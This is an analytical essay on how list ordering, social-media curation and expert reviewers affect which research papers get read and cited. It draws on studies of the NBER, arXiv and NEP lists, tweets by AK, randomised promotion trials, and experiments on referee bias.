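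Haque and Ginsparg's 2009 paper also describes two studies of whether extra exposure leads to citations, with different results. One examined journal articles covered by a newspaper, including during a strike when it prepared an edition for its archive but did not distribute it. Articles covered in normal times gained citations, while those picked during the strike did not, so the gain came from the publicity and not from the journalists' good judgement. The other study, a randomised trial at eleven journals, made some articles free to read. These articles got more downloads, but after a year they had no more citations than the rest. More downloads therefore do not always produce more citations, at least within a year, which is another reason to treat the NBER's citation figure with caution.

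### One volunteer for each subject

Nobody edits the NBER and arXiv lists the way a digest editor would. New Economics Papers (NEP) is closer to an edited digest. It is part of RePEc, a large database of economics research, and sends out about a hundred regular reports, nearly all with a single volunteer editor who decides what goes in. NEP has 77,531 subscriptions from 28,603 addresses. The mining report has six subscribers, and the report on business, economic and financial history has 6,092.

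Thomas Krichel, who co-founded the service in 1998, explains the editors' work in *NEP editors' guide*. On Monday each editor receives the week's new papers from all of economics. Software has already sorted them by their similarity to papers the editor chose in the past. The editor first picks every paper on the subject, then removes any that don't belong in the public report for another reason, such as having appeared before. The editor can then reorder the rest. Editors don't write summaries or verdicts, and readers see the authors' own abstracts.

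The sorting saves editors a lot of work, but it may also reinforce their habits, because a relevant paper of an unfamiliar kind is likely to end up near the bottom. Krichel tells editors they can be confident the relevant papers are at the top, but still advises them to search for key terms.

The editors have long insisted that they select papers by subject, not quality. Krichel and Bakkalbasi, in *Developing a predictive model of editor selectivity in a current awareness service*, tested this on 10,652 papers, of which 78% had appeared in at least one report. Papers were more likely to be included if their most prolific author had published a lot, if they had an abstract, and above all if they came from a series whose papers editors often included. For a typical paper, 100 more publications by that author would raise the chance of inclusion from 78% to about 82%. Krichel and Bakkalbasi concluded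 that the editors do use quality criteria, and that the service could count as the "opening step of a peer-review process".

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They measured a series's standing by the average number of reports in which its papers had appeared, so a series on topics that interest many editors would score well even if no editor cared about quality. The effect of the author's output is harder to explain by subject alone, but it is small. They also found that papers were less likely to be included in weeks when there were many of them, which suggests that editors aim for a certain report length and become choosier when there is more to read.

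Beyond the week's email, RePEc has used editors' choices to decide which field an economist belongs to and to weight the rankings within each field. An economist could therefore be missing from a field's ranking if the relevant editor doesn't recognise their work as part of the subject. But a school of thought that most editors might overlook can have its own report. Post Keynesian economics, which rejects much of mainstream theory, has one with 456 subscribers.

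### What happened when chance replaced the editor's order

Marco Novarese, who directs NEP, and Chris Wilson persuaded the editors of 29 reports to take part in an experiment, described in *Being in the Right Place* (Novarese and Wilson, 2013). Between September 2008 and January 2009, the editors selected and ordered their papers as usual. Subscribers didn't know that the researchers then put about a third of the lists into random order before sending them out. About two-thirds of the editors normally rearranged the software's order, mostly to move the more interesting papers up.

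The first paper got 44% more downloads than the average paper on the list when the list kept its usual order, and 28% more when the order was randomised. The 28% came from position alone. The software's and editors' judgement added the rest, as the paper they put first got about an eighth more downloads than a random paper in the same place.

The table lists these figures alongside those from arXiv and the NBER. The studies use different baselines, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

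| List | Measure | Gain from first place in the usual order | Gain when chance decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv, astrophysics (Haque and Ginsparg) | Citations | 83% | 44% |
| arXiv, high-energy theory (Haque and Ginsparg) | Citations | 50% | 38% |
| arXiv, high-energy phenomenology (Haque and Ginsparg) | Citations | 100% | 71% |
| NEP reports (Novarese and Wilson) | Downloads | 44% | 28% |
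| NBER email (Feenberg and colleagues) | Citations | Same as chance | 27% |

The NEP experiment has the best design of the three, but its numbers are small. The average paper got about five downloads through the reports, compared with 195 for an NBER paper, so 28% is one or two downloads. Novarese and Wilson did not look at citations. They found that in short lists the advantage of first place disappeared once the order was random, so order probably matters little in a digest with five items, though it might matter in one with thirty.

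Novarese and Wilson doubted that readers simply get tired as they go down a list, because the last paper did better than the one above it. Harris, Novarese and Wilson later obtained data on individual users and the order in which they picked papers. In *Being in the right place* (2021), they concluded that fatigue was the best explanation after all, with readers working down the list and then back up.

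### A different order for every reader

A few months after the working paper came out, the NBER began sending each subscriber the papers in a separate random order. Its president, Jim Poterba, announced the change to subscribers on 3 September 2015, to take effect the following week, according to Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*. Readers presumably still favour the paper listed first, but that paper now varies from reader to reader.

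arXiv's users had debated a similar change. Haque and Ginsparg report that some wanted a random order, while others objected that it would do readers a disservice, since the papers whose authors rush to be first are more likely to be important. They themselves preferred to let readers set their own preferences. The objection applies even more to a digest, whose readers want the editor's opinion of what matters most. An editor who puts the best paper first passes on real information, but also gives that paper an advantage over an almost equally good one in second place.

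Quartz expected the new system to produce fascinating data, and it should for clicks. Researchers can now compare how often people open the same paper when it is listed first and when it is listed tenth, so differences in quality between papers don't distort the comparison. But they can no longer use the NBER's email to measure how being listed first affects citations, because every paper now appears in each position about equally often.

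## Two machine learning curators on X and the citations of the papers they share

Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki posted links on X, formerly Twitter, to more than 9,000 new machine learning papers. The papers they shared have far more citations than similar papers they didn't share. However, they didn't choose papers at random, and much of the gap could exist because they picked papers that would have been cited more anyway. Randomised trials in other fields suggest that a tweet adds few citations, if any.

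### A control for each shared paper

For *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for accounts that regularly share new arXiv preprints, have a large audience and don't mainly promote their own work. Only AK and Komatsuzaki qualified. AK had shared 9,171 papers, about five a day, and Komatsuzaki 1,273. They shared half of the papers within 24 hours of their appearance on arXiv and 95% within a week. A common problem in studies like this is that curators share papers that are already popular, but these two had little time to do that.

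For each shared paper, Weissburg and colleagues looked for a control paper from the same year and the same conference or journal that was also free to read. The two papers had to fall in the same broad bands for number of authors and for the citations and h-index of both the first author and the most prominent author. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Software then paired papers whose titles and abstracts were closest in meaning. They found matches for about three-quarters of the shared papers.

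The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their controls. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The ratios are about 1.7 and 2.6, so only Komatsuzaki's fits the abstract's claim that medians were "2-3 times higher". AK's ratio deserves more weight because it rests on seven times as many papers. AK had also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared, so the two results overlap. Komatsuzaki's higher ratio could come from stricter selection or from AK also posting most of those papers.

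The differences are much too large to be due to chance, but the matching is incomplete. Every shared paper was on arXiv, usually within days of the curator's post, but the controls were not matched on whether or when they appeared there. The matching also treats papers from January and December of the same year as the same age.

Weissburg and colleagues also wanted to account for authors' institutions, but their data on affiliations were too patchy. Institutions probably matter here. Three of the five authors who appeared most often in Komatsuzaki's feed (Quoc Le, Yi Tay and Mostafa Dehghani) worked at Google in those years, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more.

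### Subtracting the gap in review scores

Matching also can't account for whatever AK and Komatsuzaki noticed when they looked at a paper, so Weissburg and colleagues added what statisticians call a negative control outcome, the average score that conference reviewers gave each paper. This score should depend on the paper's quality but not on whether it was tweeted. If shared papers also score higher than their controls, the difference indicates how much better they were to begin with.

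Each paper gets a value Y, which is 1 if its citations are above a threshold such as the median and 0 otherwise. It also gets a value N, which is 1 if its review score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect of sharing is

ATET = E[Y₁ − N₁] − E[Y₀ − N₀]

where E means the average, the subscript 1 stands for shared papers and 0 for controls. (ATET is short for "average treatment effect on the treated", here the effect on the papers that the two curators did share.) Suppose 60% of shared papers and 41% of controls are in the more cited half, a gap of 19 percentage points. If 53% of shared papers and 49% of controls are also in the better-scored half, that gap is 4 points, and the estimated effect is 19 − 4 = 15 points.

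Before any correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the top half for citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The correction made all three effects smaller, but they stayed above zero at the 95% confidence level.

Weissburg and colleagues' conclusion that sharing does less for very highly cited papers depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If the thresholds come from shared papers and controls pooled in equal numbers, a gap of 9 points in the top tenth means that about 14.5% of shared papers and 5.5% of controls get there, or 2.6 times as many. In the top half, the figures would be 59.5% and 40.5%, or 1.5 times as many. The uncorrected gap is therefore largest at the top in relative terms.

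### What a review score misses

The correction works only if the hidden advantages of shared papers widen the gap in review scores by as many points as they widen the gap in citations. If AK is good at picking papers that other researchers will want to build on, but reviewers don't score those papers higher, there would be no gap in review scores. The formula would then count the extra citations due to AK's selection as an effect of the tweet.

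Shared papers and controls had similar scores, which Weissburg and colleagues take as a sign that they had controlled for quality. But scores were available for only 939 of the 7,222 pairs, and they predict later citations very poorly. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence found a correlation of 0.05 between review scores and citations among 414 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2014. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers, which suggests that the figure for accepted papers is so low partly because their scores are all fairly high.

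The correlation between scores and citations is only 0.05, so comparing scores was unlikely to reveal whether the curators pick papers that would have been cited more anyway. Suppose the papers they pick would end up half a standard deviation above average in citations even without being shared. If these papers differed from their controls in no other way, they would score only 0.025 standard deviations higher. Chance alone typically shifts the average difference between 939 pairs by nearly twice as much.

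In one study, authors predicted the citations of their own papers better than reviewers did. After the submission deadline for ICML 2023, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions, and Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations over a 16-month period. Among accepted papers, the authors' favourites averaged 27 citations and their least favourite 14. The papers that reviewers scored highest for each author averaged 26 and the lowest 18, a difference that could be chance. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, although reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions.

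So a twofold gap in citations that review scores mostly don't reflect can arise without a curator. Authors know things about their work that AK could not learn in a day, and they may also promote their favourites harder. But a curator who sees thousands of new papers a year has the advantage of knowing what everyone else is working on.

The correction could also be wrong in the other direction, because AK and Komatsuzaki often shared papers before reviewers had scored them. If seeing the tweet led a reviewer to score a paper more generously, the correction would subtract part of the tweet's real effect. This error seems less serious, given how similar the scores were.

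### Whose papers they shared

From 2018 to 2021, most of the papers the two curators shared came from American institutions, counting only those whose country Weissburg and colleagues could identify. Over the same years, the American share of all AI preprints and similar papers fell slightly, while China's rose. The data somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because researchers working abroad for American companies often count as American and many papers had no known affiliation. Still, a researcher who relied on these feeds probably saw a smaller share of Chinese work than the field was producing.

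The gender gap was much smaller. Men were 80% of first authors on the papers AK shared and 81% on those Komatsuzaki shared, counting only authors whose gender the software could guess. In a survey of computing departments, men made up 77% of new PhDs and 76% of faculty. The difference of three to five points means little, because the software is less accurate for non-Western names and the survey covers American computing as a whole. Comparing the shared papers with their matched controls would have been more informative.

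### Computer science and physics

Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) studied promotion by anyone on X and the effect of posting a paper on arXiv before it was published at a conference or in a journal. They used 18,113 papers from computer science conferences and a sample of about 50,000 physics articles, all published by 2017, and counted citations over each paper's first five years.

Their method combines two models. One predicts a paper's citations from traits such as its venue, date, subfield and authors' records. The other predicts which papers get promoted. The estimate is right if either model is right, as long as the traits include everything that affects both promotion and citations. The table gives the estimated extra citations with 95% confidence intervals, and the gain relative to the average paper in brackets.

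| What happened to the paper | Computer science | Physics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On arXiv before formal publication | 21.1 ± 17.4 (30%) | 3.9 ± 1.1 (20%) |
| Revised on arXiv | 18.4 ± 17.6 (26%) | 4.3 ± 0.9 (22%) |
| Mentioned on X by anyone | 44.4 ± 8.0 (58%) | 6.9 ± 3.5 (29%) |
| Mentioned on X by an author | 28.4 ± 11.2 (32%) | 0.8 ± 3.9 (3%) |

A mention on X has twice the relative effect in computer science as in physics, while revising a paper, which has little to do with publicity, has a similar relative effect in both fields. Bagchi and colleagues take this as a sign that word of mouth matters more in computer science. They also found that the effect of a mention grew over the first four years in computer science but not in physics, as one would expect if each citation leads other authors to the paper. But computer science was also growing quickly, so a constant percentage advantage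 would produce a larger gap in citations every year.

The estimate for mentions on X has a serious flaw. The traits used to make tweeted and untweeted papers comparable include the number of followers of everyone who tweeted about the paper, and whether an author or a regular paper-sharing account tweeted about it. An untweeted paper has no such followers or tweets by definition, so most tweeted papers have no close match among untweeted ones. The second model separates the two groups so well that, given one random paper of each kind, it would rate the tweeted one as more likely to have a tweet 97% of the time. The figure of 44 citations therefore depends heavily on how the models extrapolate.

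Papers without tweets were also rarer in computer science (18% of papers with data) than in physics (58%). An untweeted machine learning paper was therefore unusually neglected, which could make a mention look more valuable than it was.

The arXiv estimate doesn't have this flaw, but its interval is wide, from about 4 to 38 extra citations. If posting early on arXiv does increase citations, it may explain some of the gap that Weissburg and colleagues attribute to AK and Komatsuzaki.

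### When chance picks the paper

Researchers in medicine and the life sciences have run several randomised trials of social media promotion. The best designed is by Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Eleven scientists, who had about 15,000 followers on average, each chose a journal. Every month for ten months, each scientist was randomly assigned five new articles from that journal and tweeted about one but not the other four.

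The tweets attracted readers. In the five journals with download data, tweeted articles got 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. Three years later, the tweeted articles averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar, compared with 12.0 for the controls. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the difference in another database was only 7%.

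Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024) covered this trial and quoted its conclusion that highly tweeted papers get more citations because of their "underlying value". The trial doesn't establish that. Judging by the reported p-value, the true effect on Google Scholar citations could be anywhere from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 35%. A gap as large as AK's 70% is therefore very unlikely for tweets like these, but a gain of 27%, which first place in the NBER's email seemed to bring, is still possible. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least three times as many tweeted articles to detect a 12% gain.

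One trial did report a large effect. Jessica Luc and colleagues had surgeons tweet about articles from two thoracic surgery journals, and reported that these articles gained 3.1 citations in a year while the controls gained 0.7. Phil Davis, a specialist in citation data, reconstructed the list of articles for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020). He found that it included 16 editorials, although Luc's team had said they excluded editorials. After a median of 2.4 years, tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations and controls 4.9. Citations accumulate, so a real gap of 2.4 citations should not have shrunk to 0.6. Luc and colleagues stand by their data.

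An earlier trial by Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020), *If I tweet will you cite later?*, followed 130 public health papers for at least two years and found no significant effect on downloads or citations. The first report of the trial's results had only six citations two years later, although posts about it reached accounts with up to a million followers in total. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* found that tweeted articles had somewhat fewer citations than the controls, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Branch and colleagues also describe a trial by European cardiology journals that reported a 12% gain in citations, but the promoted articles were also free to read for a day, and the gain was not significant in a more cautious analysis.

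| Trial | Promoted and control papers | Average citations | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public health (Tonia and colleagues) | 65 and 65 | 4.1 and 3.7 | +13% |
| Thoracic surgery (Luc and colleagues, as recalculated by Davis) | 112 in total | 5.5 and 4.9 | +12% |
| Cardiology (European journals) | 694 in total | not given | +12% |
| Life sciences (Branch and colleagues) | 110 and 440 | 13.4 and 12.0 | +12% |
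| Neurosurgery | 89 and 88 | 5.4 and 7.1 | −25% |

None of these results is convincing alone, but four of the five are small gains of almost the same size. A rough average, weighted toward the more precise trials, is a gain of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to just over 20%. The trials are therefore better evidence for a small effect than for no effect.

Other trials are loosely consistent with this. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, 80 promoted articles got more attention online than 82 controls, but both groups had a median of one citation after about a year. A headache journal promoted 24 papers with press releases, graphics and posts on many platforms. Those papers gained 11% to 19% more citations than 24 controls, depending on the database.

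*Promoted papers keep pulling ahead* (2026), a blog post, cites a trial by Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach in which promoted papers' citation lead over the controls was still growing after 36 months. The trial tested TrendMD, which recommends articles to people already reading something related on a publisher's website. Such readers are more likely than most people on X to be writing a paper on the subject. Davis has pointed out, however, that a single extreme outlier affected an earlier analysis of TrendMD data.

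### Why the estimates are so far apart

The gaps of roughly 70% and 160% for AK and Komatsuzaki are far larger than the 10% or so found in the trials. Selection surely explains part of the difference, since the trials remove it and the matching doesn't. But there are good reasons to think a post from AK raises citations more than the tweets in the trials did.

Weissburg and colleagues note that AK and Komatsuzaki had many more followers than the accounts in earlier studies. In the trial by Branch and colleagues, the average tweet led to 18 clicks on the paper, and accounts the size of those in the trial typically have as many followers from the general public as from science. People who follow a feed of new machine learning preprints are more likely to write machine learning papers, so they are better placed to cite the preprints they see.

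Machine learning researchers also cite preprints within weeks, so a few early readers can produce visible citations while a topic is still fashionable. In the life sciences, a reader's next paper may be years away. Longer follow-up would capture more of these later citations, but the trials that lasted two or three years still found little effect.

The studies also measured citations differently. The trials compare averages, which a few highly cited papers can dominate, while Weissburg and colleagues compare medians and the chance of passing a threshold. More importantly, the trials promoted randomly chosen papers. Someone who clicks on a random article about polar biology will often find nothing they can use. A curator's picks are more likely to be useful to their readers, so extra exposure may help those papers more than it helps the average paper.

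A causal effect well above 10% is therefore plausible for AK, but the evidence doesn't show how large it is. Komatsuzaki's feed allows a better comparison than the one Weissburg and colleagues made. The roughly 800 papers that both curators shared could be compared with the 450 or so that only Komatsuzaki shared. An expert would then have selected every paper in both groups, though AK's reasons for leaving some out would still confound the comparison.

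### From a personal feed to an open page

AK's selection has since become part of Daily Papers, a page where users vote for new arXiv papers and comment on them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, runs the page. In 2026 the company still credited its *Trending Papers* to "AK and the research community", but AK no longer chooses the papers alone. According to a Hugging Face guide, anyone who has claimed a paper as its author can submit papers, including other people's. The deadline for submitting a paper is 14 days after it appears on arXiv, according to beSpacific's *How we OCR’ed 30,000 papers using Codex, open OCR models and Jobs*, which reprints a Hugging Face text.

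The page lists far more papers than AK used to share. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,388 papers from it between May 2023 and April 2026. The monthly number rose from 259 to a peak of 923 in October 2025, about 30 a day. That is still only 2–3% of arXiv. Opening the page to submissions makes a paper less likely to go unnoticed because one person missed it, but being listed is worth less when 30 papers arrive every day.

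Readers' votes now determine much of the papers' order. The median paper gets 13 votes, one in ten gets more than 52, and the record is 664. Du and colleagues argue that such an uneven distribution shows that votes separate high-impact papers from the rest, but it may only show that attention is concentrated. Votes are public, so early ones can attract later ones and start an information cascade. Bagchi and colleagues point to an experiment in which letting people see others' choices made success harder to predict.

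Papers that combine topics that rarely appear together got twice the median votes of papers with conventional combinations. This counts against the worry that popular curation rewards only conventional work. But a language model assigned the topics, and an unusual pair of familiar topics is still easier to recognise than work whose assumptions most readers don't share.

Some readers may not need a human curator. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks new arXiv papers by how well they fit a reader's interests and by their authors' reputations. Among 10,386 papers from September and October 2026, those with an author whom the tool could confirm as an established researcher were twice as likely to reach the top tenth for early citations. But in those two months, adding reputation to a ranking based on topic alone raised the share of highly cited papers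 among the tool's top picks by only 1.1 percentage points.

The twofold difference again shows how much one can predict about a paper's citations on the day it comes out. It also shows that such a tool would tend to miss papers by newcomers. Junior researchers get some credit for having worked with established ones, but a newcomer without such co-authors gets none. AK, by contrast, could share a paper by someone nobody had heard of.

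## How expert judges treat work outside their own framework

Berzelius left Laurent's theory out of his reports and Focke missed the significance of Mendel's pea experiments, but historians can't rerun either case with a different expert to see whether the first one's framework was to blame. Experimenters can come closer by sending many experts the same manuscript with only the results changed, or by assigning experts to research proposals at random. Such studies partly support the suspicion that experts' frameworks bias their judgment, since referees in one small experiment judged a study much more harshly when its results contradicted their school of thought. However, experts also tend to be stricter about their own subject than about more distant ones, and the evidence that they mark down novel ideas is weaker than it first appears.

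### The same study with opposite results

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether rewards can backfire. Some claimed that a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Behaviourists, who favoured using rewards in classrooms, almost all denied it. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, used this dispute to test referees. He sent a report of an invented experiment on preschool children to 75 guest reviewers from a strongly behaviourist journal.

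Mahoney gave all the referees the same introduction and method description. In one version of the results, children who had won prizes for solving puzzles later kept more interest in them than children who had been free to play. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the two groups' curves, so the rewarded children kept less interest. A third group of referees saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them either for or against the behaviourist view. Sixty-seven referees replied.

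The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject, 2 accept with major revisions, 4 accept with minor revisions and 6 accept. The last column concerns a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The manuscript gave the number of children as eight, although the method required a number divisible by three.

| Version | Method | Recommendation | Referees who noticed the mistake |
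| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results agree with behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results disagree | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion agrees | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion disagrees | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees who disliked the results gave lower marks to a word-for-word identical method than referees who liked them. Of the 14 who disliked the results, 10 noticed the mistake, compared with 3 of the 12 who liked them. One referee called the agreeable version "a very fine study", while a referee of the other version found so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin.

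The mistake was in every copy, though the referees had a reasonable case for looking harder at the copies that contradicted their view. If you have good grounds for thinking that rewards work, a study that finds the opposite is more likely to contain a mistake. But when referees check only the papers that surprise them, they miss errors in papers they agree with, and the field's evidence drifts towards what they already believed.

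The groups were small, so the true gap in recommendations could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7 points. (The confidence intervals in Mahoney's table are mistakenly centred on the test statistics instead of the differences.) A general dislike of studies that find nothing can't explain the gap, because Mahoney swapped the labels, which made the unwelcome effect as large as the welcome one. But psychologists of any school might have found one direction easier to believe, and Mahoney had no comparison group from another school to test this.

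The ambiguous versions did worst, whichever side the discussion took. These referees seem to have disliked unclear results at least as much as unwelcome ones.

The referees also overestimated how closely their judgements would match those of other referees. They expected agreement of about 0.69 on their ratings of the method, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. For the recommendation, they expected 0.72 and the actual figure was 0.30.

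EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a larger study with the same pattern. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report. Reviewers whose version reported no difference found more errors, rated the methods lower and were less likely to recommend publication. They were reacting to a null result, not to a rival school. Discover magazine notes, in describing a later preregistered experiment on psychology reviewers, that earlier studies had generally found larger effects. Mahoney's figures may therefore exaggerate the usual size of the bias.

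Journals' actual decisions look more even-handed. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* followed 472 drug trials submitted to eight medical journals between 2010 and 2012. The journals published 20.9% of the trials with positive results and 20.5% of those with negative results. But *Misunderstanding publication bias* argues that figures like these cannot show that editors are unbiased. For example, authors who expect editors to be less receptive to negative results may submit only their strongest negative studies. Equal acceptance rates would then mean that editors held negative results to a higher standard.

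### Stricter with their own subject

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger experiment inside a real grant competition. An American medical school asked for research ideas on hormone-related diseases and received 150 short proposals. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school to judge them. Some had published on these diseases, while others had no connection with them. Each researcher received 15 randomly assigned proposals, without the authors' names, and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10.

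A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured each evaluator's closeness to a proposal by comparing these with the keywords on the evaluator's own papers. After adjustment for differences in evaluator generosity and proposal quality, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones did. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the effect is moderate. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness to the subject very probably caused the lower scores.

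Evaluators' scores fell steadily the closer a proposal was to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that experts see more in a proposal than outsiders do, and that most of what outsiders miss is faults. It may take years of experience to notice why an idea won't work, even though its promise is often plain on the first page. If close experts had been trying to hurt competitors, they should have been especially hard on the proposals nearest to their own work, but scores showed no sudden drop there. Distant evaluators don't seem to have been simply guessing either, because their scores varied no more than those of close evaluators.

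This complicates the idea that experts favour work resembling their own, but the keywords measure shared subject matter rather than shared assumptions. Berzelius and Laurent both studied organic compounds, so keywords would have placed them close together despite their different premises. The behaviourists in Mahoney's study were also judging a paper on their own subject. An expert could be strict with everyone in the field and strictest with those who start from different premises.

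The result suggests that the editor of a digest covering many topics could be hardest on the topic they know best and too kind about the others, so praise would mean different things in different parts of the same issue. The effect on rankings can be large. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluators' scores, the average proposal moved 32 places from its rank under all its evaluators. For comparison, two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the 32-place shift is noise, because the expert ranking used fewer scores.

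The same study is better known for finding that highly novel proposals scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimate that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. Most of this gap comes from the most novel fifth of the proposals. At lower levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score.

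This finding is less secure than the one about closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The estimate comes from 689 scores covering only about 50 proposals, and it depends heavily on statistical controls for the proposals' topics, format and authors. Across all 150 proposals, the plain correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, or a drop of about a quarter of a point from the least novel proposal to the most novel. The controls may be uncovering a real penalty that other differences had hidden, but with so few proposals they could also produce a spurious one. Close and distant evaluators didn't clearly differ in how they treated novelty. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that very novel proposals may have had worse prospects on average, in which case the evaluators were right to score them lower.

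Readers who vote on Hugging Face's page of new papers seem to have the opposite taste, since papers with unusual combinations of topics got twice the median votes there. The two results may be compatible, because voters can see from a finished paper whether the combination worked, while evaluators have to imagine whether it would.

### Better informed and more biased

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Li found that reviewers were more favourable to applicants they were close to, meaning those whose work they had cited. An earlier draft (2013) describes a data set of almost 100,000 applications.

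Bias and expertise affect such data differently. Close reviewers who are merely biased should raise the chances of weak and strong projects by about the same amount, while those who are better informed should help strong projects more. Li measured quality by later citations and found both effects. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, reports from an earlier draft that each additional close reviewer among a committee's permanent members raised the chance of funding by 3%. But committees with close reviewers were also better at identifying projects that later did well.

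On balance, the close reviewers' expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Citations are not a neutral measure of quality, since a reviewer who favours a subfield will probably cite it too, but only a large distortion would make the close reviewers look uninformed.

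Close reviewers were kinder at the NIH and harsher at the medical school. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee, so they could reward people whose work they already respected. The medical school reviewers saw only anonymous text. The studies also measured closeness differently. The NIH study used citations, which usually mean the reviewer found the applicant's work useful, while the medical school study used shared keywords, which don't imply that. Like the NIH reviewers, a digest editor knows whose work is being judged, because papers list their authors.

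Li's result implies a trade-off for anyone choosing a curator. Suppose a field has two schools, each of which produces 50 good papers and 50 weak ones. A specialist from the first school knows its work well but is lenient with it, and is too quick to dismiss the second school. A generalist treats both alike but often can't tell good from weak. They might choose like this:

| Curator | From the first school | From the second school | Share of the whole list that is good |
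| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | 45 good, 15 weak | 20 good, 5 weak | 76% |
| Generalist | 32 good, 18 weak | 32 good, 18 weak | 64% |

The specialist's list is better by almost any overall measure, with one more good paper and 16 fewer weak ones. But it omits 30 of the second school's 50 good papers, while the generalist's list omits 18. An average like Li's 3% cannot show this kind of loss, because gains in one school offset losses in the other.

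Readers who know the specialist's leaning can correct for part of it. Papers the specialist recommends are good 80% of the time if they come from the second school and 75% if they come from the first. The specialist's omissions from the second school are much less informative, because 40% of those papers are good, compared with 12.5% of those omitted from the first. A field that can support only one digest should therefore probably choose a specialist and have someone from the other school go through what the specialist left out.

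### The fourteen most cited papers

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) shows what happens to papers after a rejection, which experiments on referees can't do. It traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted about a decade earlier to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 of them. In all, 808 were eventually published somewhere.

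On the whole, the journals chose sensibly. Papers that reviewers had scored higher later received more citations. Among the rejected papers, those that editors had sent out for review were cited more than those they had rejected without review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

Missing all of the top 14 papers is less damning than it sounds, because the journals accepted so few. If the editors had picked their 62 papers at random, they would have got about one of the top 14 on average, and none about a third of the time. Editors also turned down roughly three-quarters of all manuscripts without review, so rejecting 12 of the 14 this way is not far from the usual rate. Still, the result is evidence against any great talent for spotting the biggest successes. If each of those 14 papers had had three times the normal chance of acceptance, the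 journals would have missed them all only about 3% of the time. Acceptance by *The Lancet* also brings readers, which should have helped the accepted papers into the top 14.

Siler and colleagues suggest that a policy of raising average quality may lead journals to reject unconventional work. Their citation counts are consistent with this but don't show that the 14 papers were unconventional. Heavily cited papers often describe a widely useful method, and an editor may reject an excellent laboratory study simply because the journal's readers are doctors.

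In other fields, too, journals usually avoid rejecting papers that later do well. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology, found that rejected manuscripts later received on average about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers published in a social simulation journal averaged 34.4 citations, while papers that the journal rejected and other journals published averaged 13.7. Part of these gaps may be due to the journals' readership.

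Most of this filtering happens before any referee sees the paper. A 2026 study examined five years of submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. According to CU Boulder (2026), *Science* accepted 6.1% of submissions, and its in-house editors rejected about 83% without review. (The University of Vermont puts the second figure at about 80%.) Papers with ten or more authors were three times as likely to be published as papers with one to five. CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science* reports that acceptance rates differed much less by gender (6.4% for men and 5.3% for women) than by author status or topic.

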